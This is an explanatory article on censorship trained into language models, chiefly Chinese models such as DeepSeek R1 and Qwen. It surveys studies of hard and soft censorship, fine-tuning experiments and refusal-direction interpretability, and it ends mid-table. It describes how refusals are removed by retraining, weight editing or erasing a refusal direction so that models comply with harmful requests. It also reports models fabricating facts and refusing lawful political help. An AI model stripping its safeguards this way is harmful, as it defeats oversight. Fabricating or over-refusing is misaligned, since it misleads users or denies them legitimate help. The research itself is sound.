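# Censorship trained into language models: why it is fragile and what it costs users and developers

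## What embedded censorship is and where it sits in a language model

Embedded censorship is the practice of training a language model to refuse certain subjects or to give distorted answers about them. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text; ChatGPT runs on one. Its developer can limit the output from outside, with a filter that checks each message, or can train the limit into the model itself. A limit trained into the model is called an embedded restriction, and every copy of the model contains it. The most thoroughly measured examples come from China, where the law requires AI services to "uphold the core socialist values" and where companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also offer their models as free downloads. Developers in other countries use much the same training to make models decline certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon.

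Where a restriction sits affects what a user sees. In January 2025 Fortune (2025) asked DeepSeek's new model R1 for information about Xi Jinping, China's president. The version in DeepSeek's online service gave none. A small version running on a laptop answered, and it also answered questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, though it balked when asked whether Xi had done any bad things. (It took the same question about Donald Trump without trouble.)

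The two tests differed in the model as well as in the setting, so they don't show that the censorship sits only in the website. The laptop copy was a different model, which DeepSeek had made by distillation, meaning that it trained one model on the outputs of another. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied the full R1 and found that the restriction persists when people run the model privately. The model flatly refused a request to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square.

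In other cases, the model answers but the service hides the answer. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues intercepted the traffic between five Chinese chatbots and their own browser. When they asked Alibaba's Qwen who leads China, their computer received the model's answer, Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a content-security warning.

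### How a developer makes a model

A model consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. Lin (2026) explains where they come from in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. In the first phase, pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, training minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next token. The weights end up holding a lossy compression of the text, including its facts, styles and gaps, rather than a list of ready-made replies.

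A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The developer turns it into an assistant through post-training. Post-training usually starts with example instructions paired with good replies. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. A developer who wants refusals on a subject can include them in the examples or reward them in the comparisons.

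Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. For this reason, the six misconceptions Lin lists include the common view that post-training is a detachable filter on top of a neutral core. The model wasn't neutral before post-training either, since the pretraining text already carries the norms and omissions of whoever wrote and selected it.

A language model outputs probabilities for possible next tokens, and software draws one token after another from them, so the same question can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Reasoning models such as R1 write out reasoning before the answer. On sensitive Chinese subjects, R1 often leaves the reasoning section empty and gives a stock reply, a pattern known as thought suppression.

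Most people use a finished model through a host, which runs it on suitable computers and may add standing instructions that the user never sees, a web search, and filters. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their leading models, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and others publish theirs. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and use it as they like (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

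### Three places for a restriction

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, lists three possible sources of a restriction: the model's training text, fine-tuning, and filtering applied afterward. Who can change a restriction depends largely on its source.

The earliest point at which censorship can enter a model is its training text. If a state has removed a subject from the web pages in one language, a model trained on those pages will learn to leave it out too, even if nobody at the company intended that. Noels, Bied and colleagues cite a finding by Ahmed and Knockel that even Western models avoid topics prohibited in China when questioned in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland. The effect was absent in Traditional Chinese, which readers in Taiwan and Hong Kong use. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds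 of political questions to models from several countries. Most of the models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English. The gap was much larger in the Chinese models, though, so training text is unlikely to be the only cause. Ozerov also suspects that models infer the type of user from the language and adjust their answers accordingly, which would produce such a gap even if no text were missing.

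The developer chooses a model's training text before training begins. Someone who downloads the model later cannot restore a page the developer left out. They can train the model further on new text, but that changes its weights.

The weights are where post-training puts a restriction. The developer can alter them at any time, and so can anybody who holds a copy. Lin describes outside groups that retrained R1 on factual answers to the suppressed questions, or edited the weights directly, and reported far fewer political refusals with the model's reasoning largely intact. Someone who reaches a closed model through a website has no such option. Most people who download a model never touch its weights either, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* warns that they may pass its restrictions on to their own products without noticing. The problem is current: *Measurements of censorship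 and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes tests by the company Interpretic AI in which the downloadable Qwen3.8-27B still censored political answers in Chinese. (Interpretic AI publishes a decensored version of that model, so it has an interest in the result, and by the start of November nobody independent had repeated the tests.)

A service-layer filter is software that the host runs separately from the model. It may be a keyword list or a second model that reads the traffic, and it can act on the user's question, search results, or the answer as it is generated. Ablove and colleagues found that all five chatbots they studied had blocking at both the question and answer stages. They argue that Chinese providers need such filters because post-training is too unreliable to satisfy a strict legal duty. The host can change its filter quickly without changing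 the model. A downloaded copy of the model doesn't include the filter, and another company hosting the same weights may install a different one or none.

An outsider can separate the filter from the weights of an open-weight model by running a private copy. Lin notes that the boundary between the two is opaque in a closed model.

### Hard and soft censorship

A restriction in any of these places can be obvious to the user or hidden. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) calls an explicit refusal hard censorship and the selective omission or playing down of key facts soft censorship. The researchers asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia to describe each of 2,371 political figures, in each of the six official UN languages that the model supported. Of the 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals.

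They sorted the refusals by form, which gives a clue to where each one originates. An error message, or the same canned text in reply to quite different questions, suggests a filter, while a refusal in varying words more likely comes from the model's weights. Error messages came only from DeepSeek and Google's Gemini, and canned texts came mainly from the two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT. Every model produced some refusals in varying words. Not all of these are necessarily censorship, because a reply counted as a refusal even if the model only wrote that it did not know the person.

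The models tended to refuse more questions about people from their developers' own countries. Both Russian models refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia, and DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Gemini with its default safety filters on refused most often of the Western models, and its refusal rate was highest for people from the United States and other developed countries.

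Soft censorship is harder to measure, because somebody has to decide what a complete answer would have contained. Noels and colleagues based that standard on what most models included. They used a second model to record whether each description credited or accused the person under a list of norms, such as human rights or the prohibition of genocide. If at least 80% of the models mentioned a given credit or accusation, leaving it out counted as soft censorship. Unlike DeepSeek, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures, but it omitted a lot by this test. Anthropic's Claude also scored high on omission, which may mostly reflect its shorter answers. The figures for China rest on limited evidence, since the models reached a consensus on at least one accusation of a crime for only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures in that comparison, and most of the models used to set the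 consensus were Western.

This measure catches omissions but would miss a false statement about the right person. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax models frequently state incorrect facts about sensitive Chinese subjects, as well as refusing to answer and leaving facts out. Soft censorship therefore has to include falsified answers, and it may now be more important than refusal. Ozerov found in October 2026 that DeepSeek's latest model still often refused on political topics, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed the official position instead. Counting only refusals would make those other models look uncensored.

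### Is a safety refusal censorship?

Noels and colleagues define censorship as deliberate restriction of a model's output. They concede in a footnote that an outsider often cannot assess intent, and they use the word more loosely. A model that will not explain how to build a bomb is censored in this looser sense. Some people accept this and ask who gave the developer the authority to decide what counts as harm. Others think the word implies the suppression of legitimate speech, and that using it for bomb recipes assumes they are legitimate.

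Naseh and colleagues use "censorship" for both cases and distinguish them by how many models share the behaviour. Global censorship is refusal common to most models, on topics such as weapons, attacks on computer systems, and sexual material involving children. Local censorship is specific to one model and reflects its owner's policy. To isolate local cases, they gathered questions on sensitive Chinese subjects, removed any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept the roughly 10,030 that R1 still censored. When they tried an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on such subjects, OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused around 83% of them, because many asked for something harmful in a Chinese setting.

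The division is easy to apply, but it measures agreement between developers, not their reasons. If every company's models avoided the same political topic, the method would classify this as global censorship, the same category as refusing to give bomb-making instructions.

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to find out why models refuse prompts by removing the political content and checking whether the models still refused. They built 3,600 explicitly political prompts and gave them to seven models. Half came from tweets that the platform had removed or withheld, often at a government's request, and half from prompts sensitive in China, which they adapted to other countries. They then had GPT-4o reduce each prompt to its topics, and asked the models only whether they could answer questions about those topics. The refusal rate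 is the share of usable answers that were complete refusals.

| Model | Refusal rate, original prompts | Refusal rate, topics only | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% | 57.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled, 70B) | 25.8% | 11.8% | 54.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% | 89.6% |
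| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | 65.6% |

The data do not firmly support Yadav and colleagues' conclusion that most models practise some censorship, or their singling out of DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama 3.1 8B, 87% of the answers to the topics-only prompts were irrelevant or nonsensical, so its censorship figure of 26.7% is based on roughly 460 usable answers out of 3,600. The "DeepSeek R1" they tested was a Llama model distilled from R1.

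Yadav and colleagues are inconsistent about what the fall in refusals means. In their introduction, they treat it as the sign of political censorship, reasoning that if the model answers once the politics is removed, politics was why it refused. But their formula counts the remaining refusals as censorship, because a bare topic gives no safety reason to refuse. Llama 3.3 70B is the worst political censor of the seven models by the first measure and the mildest by the second. Genuine safety refusals would also produce a fall, because reducing a prompt to its topics removes any harmful request along with the politics.

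Their other method is more targeted. It uses a mathematical technique called LEACE to erase the information that marks a prompt as political from the model's internal representation of it, while preserving the rest, including any harmful content, as far as possible. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate dropped from 63.1% to 14.9%, and OLMo's from 21.0% to 9.4%. This is decent evidence that political content caused many of the refusals by Llama, an American model from Meta. But the erasure can also damage a model. It left LlamaGuard 3, which screens unsafe text, unable to function at all. They also reported no erasure results for Chinese models.

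Nobody yet has a dependable way to infer a developer's motive from a refusal. The two purposes still need separate names, so political censorship here means withholding or distorting political information to suit a government or a developer, and a safety refusal is one meant to prevent harm. The two may differ little in the weights, since developers train both in with similar tools. We can therefore ask of both why restrictions in the weights give way so easily, what problems they cause for users and for the developer who has to vouch for the model, and whether being easy to get around defeats their purpose. According to the fragility argument, it does, because the restriction fails against anyone determined to get past it and still burdens everyone else, so the developer would do better without it.

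## How a restriction is trained in and what the answers look like

Developers can train a restriction into a model's weights with the same procedure that teaches the model to answer a cooking question politely. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) that the Chinese government's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to prevent illegal output by screening and by retraining their models.

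### Teaching by example

Developers usually train in a restriction through supervised fine-tuning, using prompts paired with the replies the model should give. The objective is to lower the average of −log *p*, as in pretraining, but only over the tokens of the reply. If the reply is an apology, each pass makes its first words more probable after that prompt, and each later word more probable after the ones before it. The model learns to recite a paragraph of government doctrine, or to give a safety refusal, in the same way.

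Training in a restriction changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so it also changes the replies to prompts that resemble the training examples. A model that has learned to recite doctrine when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement will probably do the same when asked about Taiwan's elections. The developer wants some of this spread, since nobody can write an example for every possible question, but has only indirect control over how far it goes.

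A few examples can be enough because the model already has most of what it needs. Its pretraining data included plenty of apologies and official prose. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports that models can also already tell sensitive subjects from ordinary ones. Frank trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of eight open-weight models, using prompts on five subjects that are sensitive in China and matched neutral prompts, and then tested them on a sixth subject. Accuracy at each model's best layer was between 94% and 100%. It was 99% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which has no obvious reason to have learned Chinese censorship. These figures are somewhat inflated, since each test used only two to eight prompts and Frank picked the best layer afterwards. But if they are roughly right, fine-tuning only has to attach a new reply to a category that the model can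 already recognise.

### Thirty answers about Taiwan

Naseh and colleagues measured how few examples it takes to train in a restriction. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, and a published set of 1,000 examples for distilling reasoning skills into such a model. They then added up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to the set, each with an empty reasoning section and a stock pro-government reply. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each mixture for five passes and asked each copy 200 other questions about Taiwan. GPT-4.1 judged which replies were censored.

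With 30 added answers, less than 3% of the training set, the model censored 191 of the 200 questions (95.5%). With just ten answers chosen at random, it censored 82%.

Naseh and colleagues then varied the ten training examples. Taking one clearly worded question from each of ten subtopics raised the rate only to 84.5%. Replacing all ten replies with the same one-sentence refusal raised it to 98.5%, higher than with 30 stock answers. They suggest that a fixed reply is easier for the model to memorise. This fits how fine-tuning works, because ten copies of one sentence all push the weights towards the same tokens, while ten different paragraphs of doctrine share only a tone and some phrases. An open refusal therefore seems to be the easiest restriction to train in, though it is also the easiest for users to notice.

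The training also affected subjects that none of the added answers mentioned. As the number of added answers grew, the model censored more questions from ten other categories sensitive in China, though the effect was strongest for Taiwan. It also more often skipped its written reasoning on questions in biology, chemistry and physics, though its answer could still be right. It had apparently learned both the doctrine and the habit of leaving the reasoning empty.

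Models in public use show signs of similar spillover. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* cites an analysis that found Communist Party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism.

Naseh and colleagues also tested whether the added answers made the model worse at its intended tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests, AIME 2024 and MATH 500, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

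| Censored answers added | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before fine-tuning | 16.7 | 77.0 | 33.8 |
| 0 | 16.7 | 84.6 | 41.9 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 81.0 | 41.9 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 80.0 | 46.0 |
| 5 | 23.0 | 82.2 | 46.0 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 81.0 | 44.9 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 82.8 | 43.0 |
| 30 | 20.0 | 81.2 | 43.4 |

They conclude that performance was largely unaffected, which is fair for two of the three tests. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so most of the score changes amount to one or two problems, and the science scores stayed level or rose. But on MATH 500, every copy trained on censored answers scored about two to five points lower than the copy trained on none. The drop didn't grow with the number of censored answers added, and it may be due to chance because each copy has only one score.

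A bigger doubt is that the starting model, Qwen2.5, comes from a Chinese company and already had some political training. Human reviewers found party propaganda in 94% of the 32 answers that a Qwen2.5 model of the same size gave to Frank's sensitive prompts in Chinese. The Taiwan experiment was in English, where Qwen2.5 is more forthcoming, but the 30 training answers may still have strengthened an existing tendency. A model without that history might need more examples. The experiment also shows only what would be enough to train in a restriction, and DeepSeek may have trained R1 quite differently.

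### What R1 writes when it censors

The answers that Naseh and colleagues added came from their collection of roughly 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. They started with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but were archived by the news organisation China Digital Times. From these articles they derived 96 categories of sensitive subjects, and GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions on them. The researchers also searched about 85 million posts each from Reddit and Twitter for relevant questions. They then removed unsafe prompts and kept only those that R1 censored.

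The collection was built to contain only questions that R1 censors, so it cannot be used to estimate how often R1 censors sensitive questions in general. It is good evidence of the form the censorship takes. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to the Chinese government in 97.3% of cases and openly refused in only 2.7%. For instance, when asked for the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had been "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory since ancient times" and looked forward to reunification, but gave none of that background. R1 left the reasoning section empty before both kinds of answer. This thought suppression also corresponds to a recognisable pattern in the model's internal activity.

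A second test gives a better estimate of how often R1 censors. Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories, 2,880 in total, and this time counted every reply. Even in English, R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 of the categories and more than 90% of the questions in 86. The lowest rate, 66.7%, was for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign of 1958 to 1962. The categories came from censored articles, so these rates are for subjects on which the state is known to delete text.

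Some of R1's censorship may have been present before its own training. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of the 10,030 prompts. The researchers had selected those prompts because R1 censored them, so almost any other model would censor fewer of them. The other 87% is therefore not a reliable measure of how much censorship the remaining training added.

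### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, an audit of R1 from the same period, reported a much lower figure. Researchers asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive as a social issue in China. They also asked about 20 topics with no link to China, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires. They then compared R1's written reasoning with its final answer to see whether the answer left out anything the reasoning had mentioned.

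Twelve topics (1.9%) produced hard censorship. DeepSeek's service returned an error for four of them and a blank reply for eight. For each of the others, the researchers calculated a relevance score:

relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning)

For 72 of the 646 topics (11.1%), the score was zero, meaning that R1 reasoned about the topic and then gave an answer that contained none of its keywords. None of the 20 unrelated topics produced either result. Off-topic answers were more common for specific events than for broad issues. Legal institutions, politics and history were the most heavily censored themes, and there was no detectable censorship of technology or the environment.

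Together, those two results cover only 13% of the topics, whereas Naseh and colleagues found near-total censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* suggests that Naseh and colleagues got higher rates because they tested distilled versions of R1. This can't be the reason, because their high rates came from the full R1, and the distilled models censored no more than 0.3% of the English prompts.

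The difference between the two measures is a more likely cause. A stock answer about Taiwan contains the word "Taiwan", so it passes the keyword test, but Naseh and colleagues would have counted it as censored. An invitation to comment on a social issue is also milder than many of the questions people post on Reddit. Neither point explains why R1 wrote out its reasoning in one study and skipped it in the other. The audit ran through DeepSeek's own service in February and March 2025, so a service-layer filter could have produced some of its results and very probably produced the error messages.

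The audit's second comparison is less convincing. The researchers fed R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have given. On 52 of the 286 event topics, "transparency" appeared in V3's answer but not in R1's. On broad issues, R1 used "innovation", a favourite word of the party newspaper *People's Daily*, more often than V3 for 49 topics and less often for 17. But two models will differ in vocabulary on any subject, and the audit has no matching word lists for the 20 unrelated topics. V3 also censors some of these subjects, so it is a poor standard for a full answer.

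### Refusals and falsehoods across nine models

Pan and Xu put the same 145 questions to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones. Each question asked the model to introduce a person, event, organisation or policy. They drew the questions from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations with every model except Ernie Bot, for which the total was lower.

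A reply counted as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". It counted as completely inaccurate if it missed the key components of the right answer. A reply about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and was arrested. The automatic accuracy check matched human judgments 83% of the time.

The table shows the results in Chinese, mostly from the regression in Pan and Xu's supplement. A range covers runs at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The last column is calculated from the other two, dividing the share of replies that were inaccurate by the share that were not refusals.

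| Model | Refusals | Completely inaccurate | Inaccurate, as a share of non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60.2% | 8.3% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 36.5% | 21.5–22.6% | 34–36% |
| Ernie Bot | 31.7–32.0% | 17.7% | 26% |
| ChatGLM | 9.9% | 8.6% | 10% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | 2.8% | not measured | – |
| GPT-4 | 1.6–2.4% | 10.0–10.7% | 10–11% |
| Llama 2 | 1.3% | not measured | – |
| GPT-4o | 0–0.1% | 7.8–8.0% | 8% |
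| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 6.2–7.1% | 6–7% |

About a fifth of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely wrong, as were about a third of DeepSeek's. BaiChuan looks about as accurate as the American models only if the many questions it didn't answer are included in the total. Not all of the wrong answers come from censorship, since the American models also got 6% to 11% completely wrong, presumably because they knew little about some of the people and events. ChatGLM's share of completely wrong answers was no higher than GPT-4's.

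Pan and Xu sort the completely inaccurate answers into three patterns:

- **Refutation** disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one.
- **Avoidance** leaves out the central facts. A reply about internet censorship in China did not mention blocking mechanisms such as the Great Firewall, and said that the government manages the internet according to law.
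- **Fabrication** replaces the facts with false ones. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology.

A reader who knows nothing about Liu Xiaobo cannot recognise the last answer as censorship, or even as an error. Pan and Xu expect such readers to bear most of the harm, because people who already know the subject often ask only to test the model.

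They also report that Chinese models gave shorter answers, but this finding is weaker. Excluding refusals, DeepSeek's answers were about as long as GPT-4's or slightly longer, and GPT-4o's unusually long answers account for much of the difference between the two groups.

Gaps in the training text, rather than deliberate restriction, could explain some of the difference between Chinese and foreign models, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it. Decades of censorship have removed many subjects from Chinese web pages, so if training text were the whole explanation, the difference should largely disappear in English. Pan and Xu also put the questions to eight of the models in English (all but Ernie Bot). Models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models.

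Pan and Xu also tested whether the Chinese models refused more often because they were weaker or built for a different market. They picked out 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can look up on the search engine Baidu, such as the charity law, the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and Mao and Xi Jinping, for whom there is a well-publicised official account. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these questions, and the gap between the groups narrowed sharply. A model that was generally weak or prone to refusing would have done badly on both kinds of question.

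Pan and Xu warn that their study doesn't establish cause. It compares existing models at one time, and nobody assigned companies to be regulated or unregulated. The ChatGLM results hint at an effect of regulation, since the version they used came out before the Chinese measures took effect in August 2023 and refused far less than the later Chinese models. But ChatGLM also has academic origins, which might explain its openness equally well.

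### Models released in 2026

Most of the models in that comparison date from 2023. Newer ones refuse direct questions less, and Frank found this change within a single family, Qwen. On 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B refused 6%, its 2025 successor Qwen3-8B refused 25%, and two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none. Over the same period, a steering score that runs from 1 (neutral) to 5 (party propaganda that denies established facts) rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to 5.00.

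The direction is more believable than the exact scores, because the sample is tiny and Google's Gemini was the judge. In a related task, Frank found that Gemini labeled answers as evasive about three times as often as a human reviewer did. Two of the larger Qwen3.5 model's answers were so short and formulaic that Gemini also marked them as refusals.

Qwen3 models also still frequently write falsehoods about some subjects, such as the banned religious movement Falun Gong (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026).

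In a much larger test, published in September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha asked models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot about 967 sensitive topics. Only 17% to 41% of the answers were balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report. In the rest, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer.

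Not every model follows this pattern. Ozerov quotes GLM-5.3 Flash, a current model from the Chinese company Zhipu, answering "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights and then listing the evidence. Ozerov also found that in routine, non-political tasks, some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, used official terms that imply Taiwan belongs to China.

Hard refusals remain common when users ask for help with a task rather than for information. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures whether models will work with political claims, including criticism of China of the kind found in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests and 18% of China-critical ones. The compliance rate of Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 64 points lower on China-critical requests than on benign ones, but the company's filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before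 the model could answer, so up to 27.5 of those points may be due to the filter rather than the model's weights. For ten of the 19 models tested, the drop was less than 10 points.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about a fictional place. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities and recommended official channels.

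General caution can't explain such a gap, because the requests were otherwise identical. Four American models also refused more often when the subject was China, 22.9% of the time compared with 0% for the foreign democracy. This suggests that some of the sensitivity doesn't come from Chinese regulation. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's filter as refusals, so they can't tell how much of the effect comes from the models' weights.

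The four Chinese models were much less likely to refuse outright in Chinese than in English. They more often deflected, giving heavily qualified replies or advice to use official channels. They did this in 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

Liu and colleagues also varied what the user wanted to do. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often tolerate criticism of the government and concentrate on posts that could lead to collective action. The models partly followed this pattern, refusing 59.7% of requests to help organise something and 32.6% of requests to express an opinion. They also refused 53.7% of requests to organise *in support* of the government.

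However, they also refused 41.7% of requests that only criticised the government. Three of the models could evidently distinguish such criticism from mobilising requests, because they correctly labelled it as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time when the researchers asked for a classification instead of help. The models thus restrict more than the human censors in the earlier research did. Developers may have intended this because the law punishes a forbidden answer more than an unnecessary refusal. Or the effect of the training may have spread beyond its examples, as it did in the Taiwan experiment. Liu and colleagues could observe only the models' behaviour, which fits both explanations.

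## How refusal is represented inside the model

Tests of a model's behaviour can't show whether it refuses a question about Taiwan by the same mechanism as a question about explosives. If the weights are public, researchers can look for the mechanism by recording the model's internal activations as it processes each question.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, usually a few dozen. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, 4,096 of them in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Each layer adjusts these numbers and passes the result on, and the final list determines the probabilities for the next token. These lists are the model's internal activity, which depends on the text even though the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next.

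### The refusal direction

A list of 4,096 numbers describes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, just as two numbers describe a point on a map. If refused requests tend to fall in a different region from answered ones, a line from the answered requests to the refused ones gives a refusal direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) calculates it at each layer as a difference between two averages:

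*r* = (average activity on refused requests) − (average activity on answered requests)

The idea comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. In each model, erasing one direction from the internal activity made the model comply with many harmful requests that it would normally refuse, and adding the same direction made it refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

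Arditi and colleagues averaged over harmful and harmless requests rather than refused and answered ones. The two definitions nearly coincide if a model refuses almost all harmful requests and few others, but they can differ. *Minionese* (2026) describes a finding by Zhao and colleagues that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, so a model may still represent a request as harmful after its refusal is suppressed. For political censorship, the definition based on refusals is more useful because most of the questions aren't harmful.

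### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, and the second represented the content of the request. If the average activity is (3, 1) for refused requests and (1, 1) for answered ones, the refusal direction is (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0), which lies along the first axis.

A new request produces the activity (2.8, 0.5). Only the first coordinate affects its position along the refusal direction. The halfway point between the averages is 2, and 2.8 is on the refused side, so the request is classified as "refuse". The result would be the same if the second coordinate were 5 or −5.

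If something lowers the first coordinate to 1.2, the model treats the request as one to answer, while the second coordinate stays at 0.5. In a model arranged like this, training has blocked access to the knowledge without removing it.

A real model may not separate refusal from content so neatly. If the averages were (3, 2) and (1, 1), the refusal direction would be (2, 1), and erasing it from (2.8, 0.5) would leave (0.36, −0.72), which changes the content as well as the refusal.

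Frank saw something like this in Qwen3-8B after erasing a direction that separates politically sensitive prompts from neutral ones. The refusals stopped, but 39% of the 96 answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and another 20% gave the wrong date. Only 1% were accurate. The same change produced no wrong events in GLM-4, a distilled R1 or Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, and Frank concludes that these three store the facts separately from the restriction. That may be right, but the test was weak. Of 32 answers from these models, 15 were accurate before the change and 17 after, so there was little censorship to remove.

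### From recognising a subject to refusing it

A model can recognise a sensitive subject without refusing to discuss it. Frank found that Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, internally distinguishes sensitive political prompts from neutral ones, yet it refused none of the sensitive prompts in English and about 6% in Chinese. Frank therefore divides the process into three steps: detecting the subject, choosing a type of response (routing), and writing the response. On this account, post-training mainly teaches the routing.

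In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) tried to trace the routing in three small models. In Qwen3-8B, the sensitive subject becomes detectable at layers 15 and 16. At layer 17, one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, focuses on the sensitive word. Other heads in later layers then strengthen the signal towards refusal. When Frank disabled the head at layer 17, five of the six later heads tested contributed less. The head itself supplies under 1% of the direct push towards refusal, so Frank describes it as a trigger. A stronger trigger could exist, because this part of the analysis compared only ten of the model's 1,152 heads.

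Disabling a trigger barely affects what the model writes. In a sample scored by people, Phi-4-mini refused all 33 harmful requests, and it still refused 32 when Frank disabled its trigger. Disabling ten heads spread across several layers reduced this to 8. In Gemma 2 2B, even disabling a group of heads left 29 of 30 refusals in place.

Refusal can be spread across a network and still be controlled by a single direction, because many heads can each add a little activity along that direction. Erasing the direction would cancel all their contributions at once, so refusal can still be easy to remove.

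### Thought suppression

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks whether it refuses or complies, which they call a refusal–compliance vector. To find it, they scored each prompt by whether the model's replies opened with phrases of refusal or compliance. Shifting the activity away from refusal cut Gemma 7B's average refusal probability on a set of harmful requests from 0.94 to 0.02. Shifting Qwen2.5-7B's activity toward refusal raised its refusal probability on harmless requests from 0.01 to 1.00. The effect was weaker in some models, such as Llama 2 7B, which reached only 0.47 on the harmless requests.

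They then studied three Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Besides refusing, these models sometimes skip their written reasoning, which is called thought suppression. The table gives the share of 1,455 prompts about subjects sensitive in China on which the models did either. The last column is the difference between the previous two.

| Model size | Refused | Skipped reasoning | Skipped reasoning and refused | Skipped reasoning without refusing |
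|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 25.0% | 59.8% | 24.8% | 35.0% |
| 7B | 32.4% | 75.3% | 31.5% | 43.8% |
| 32B | 43.6% | 74.8% | 41.6% | 33.2% |

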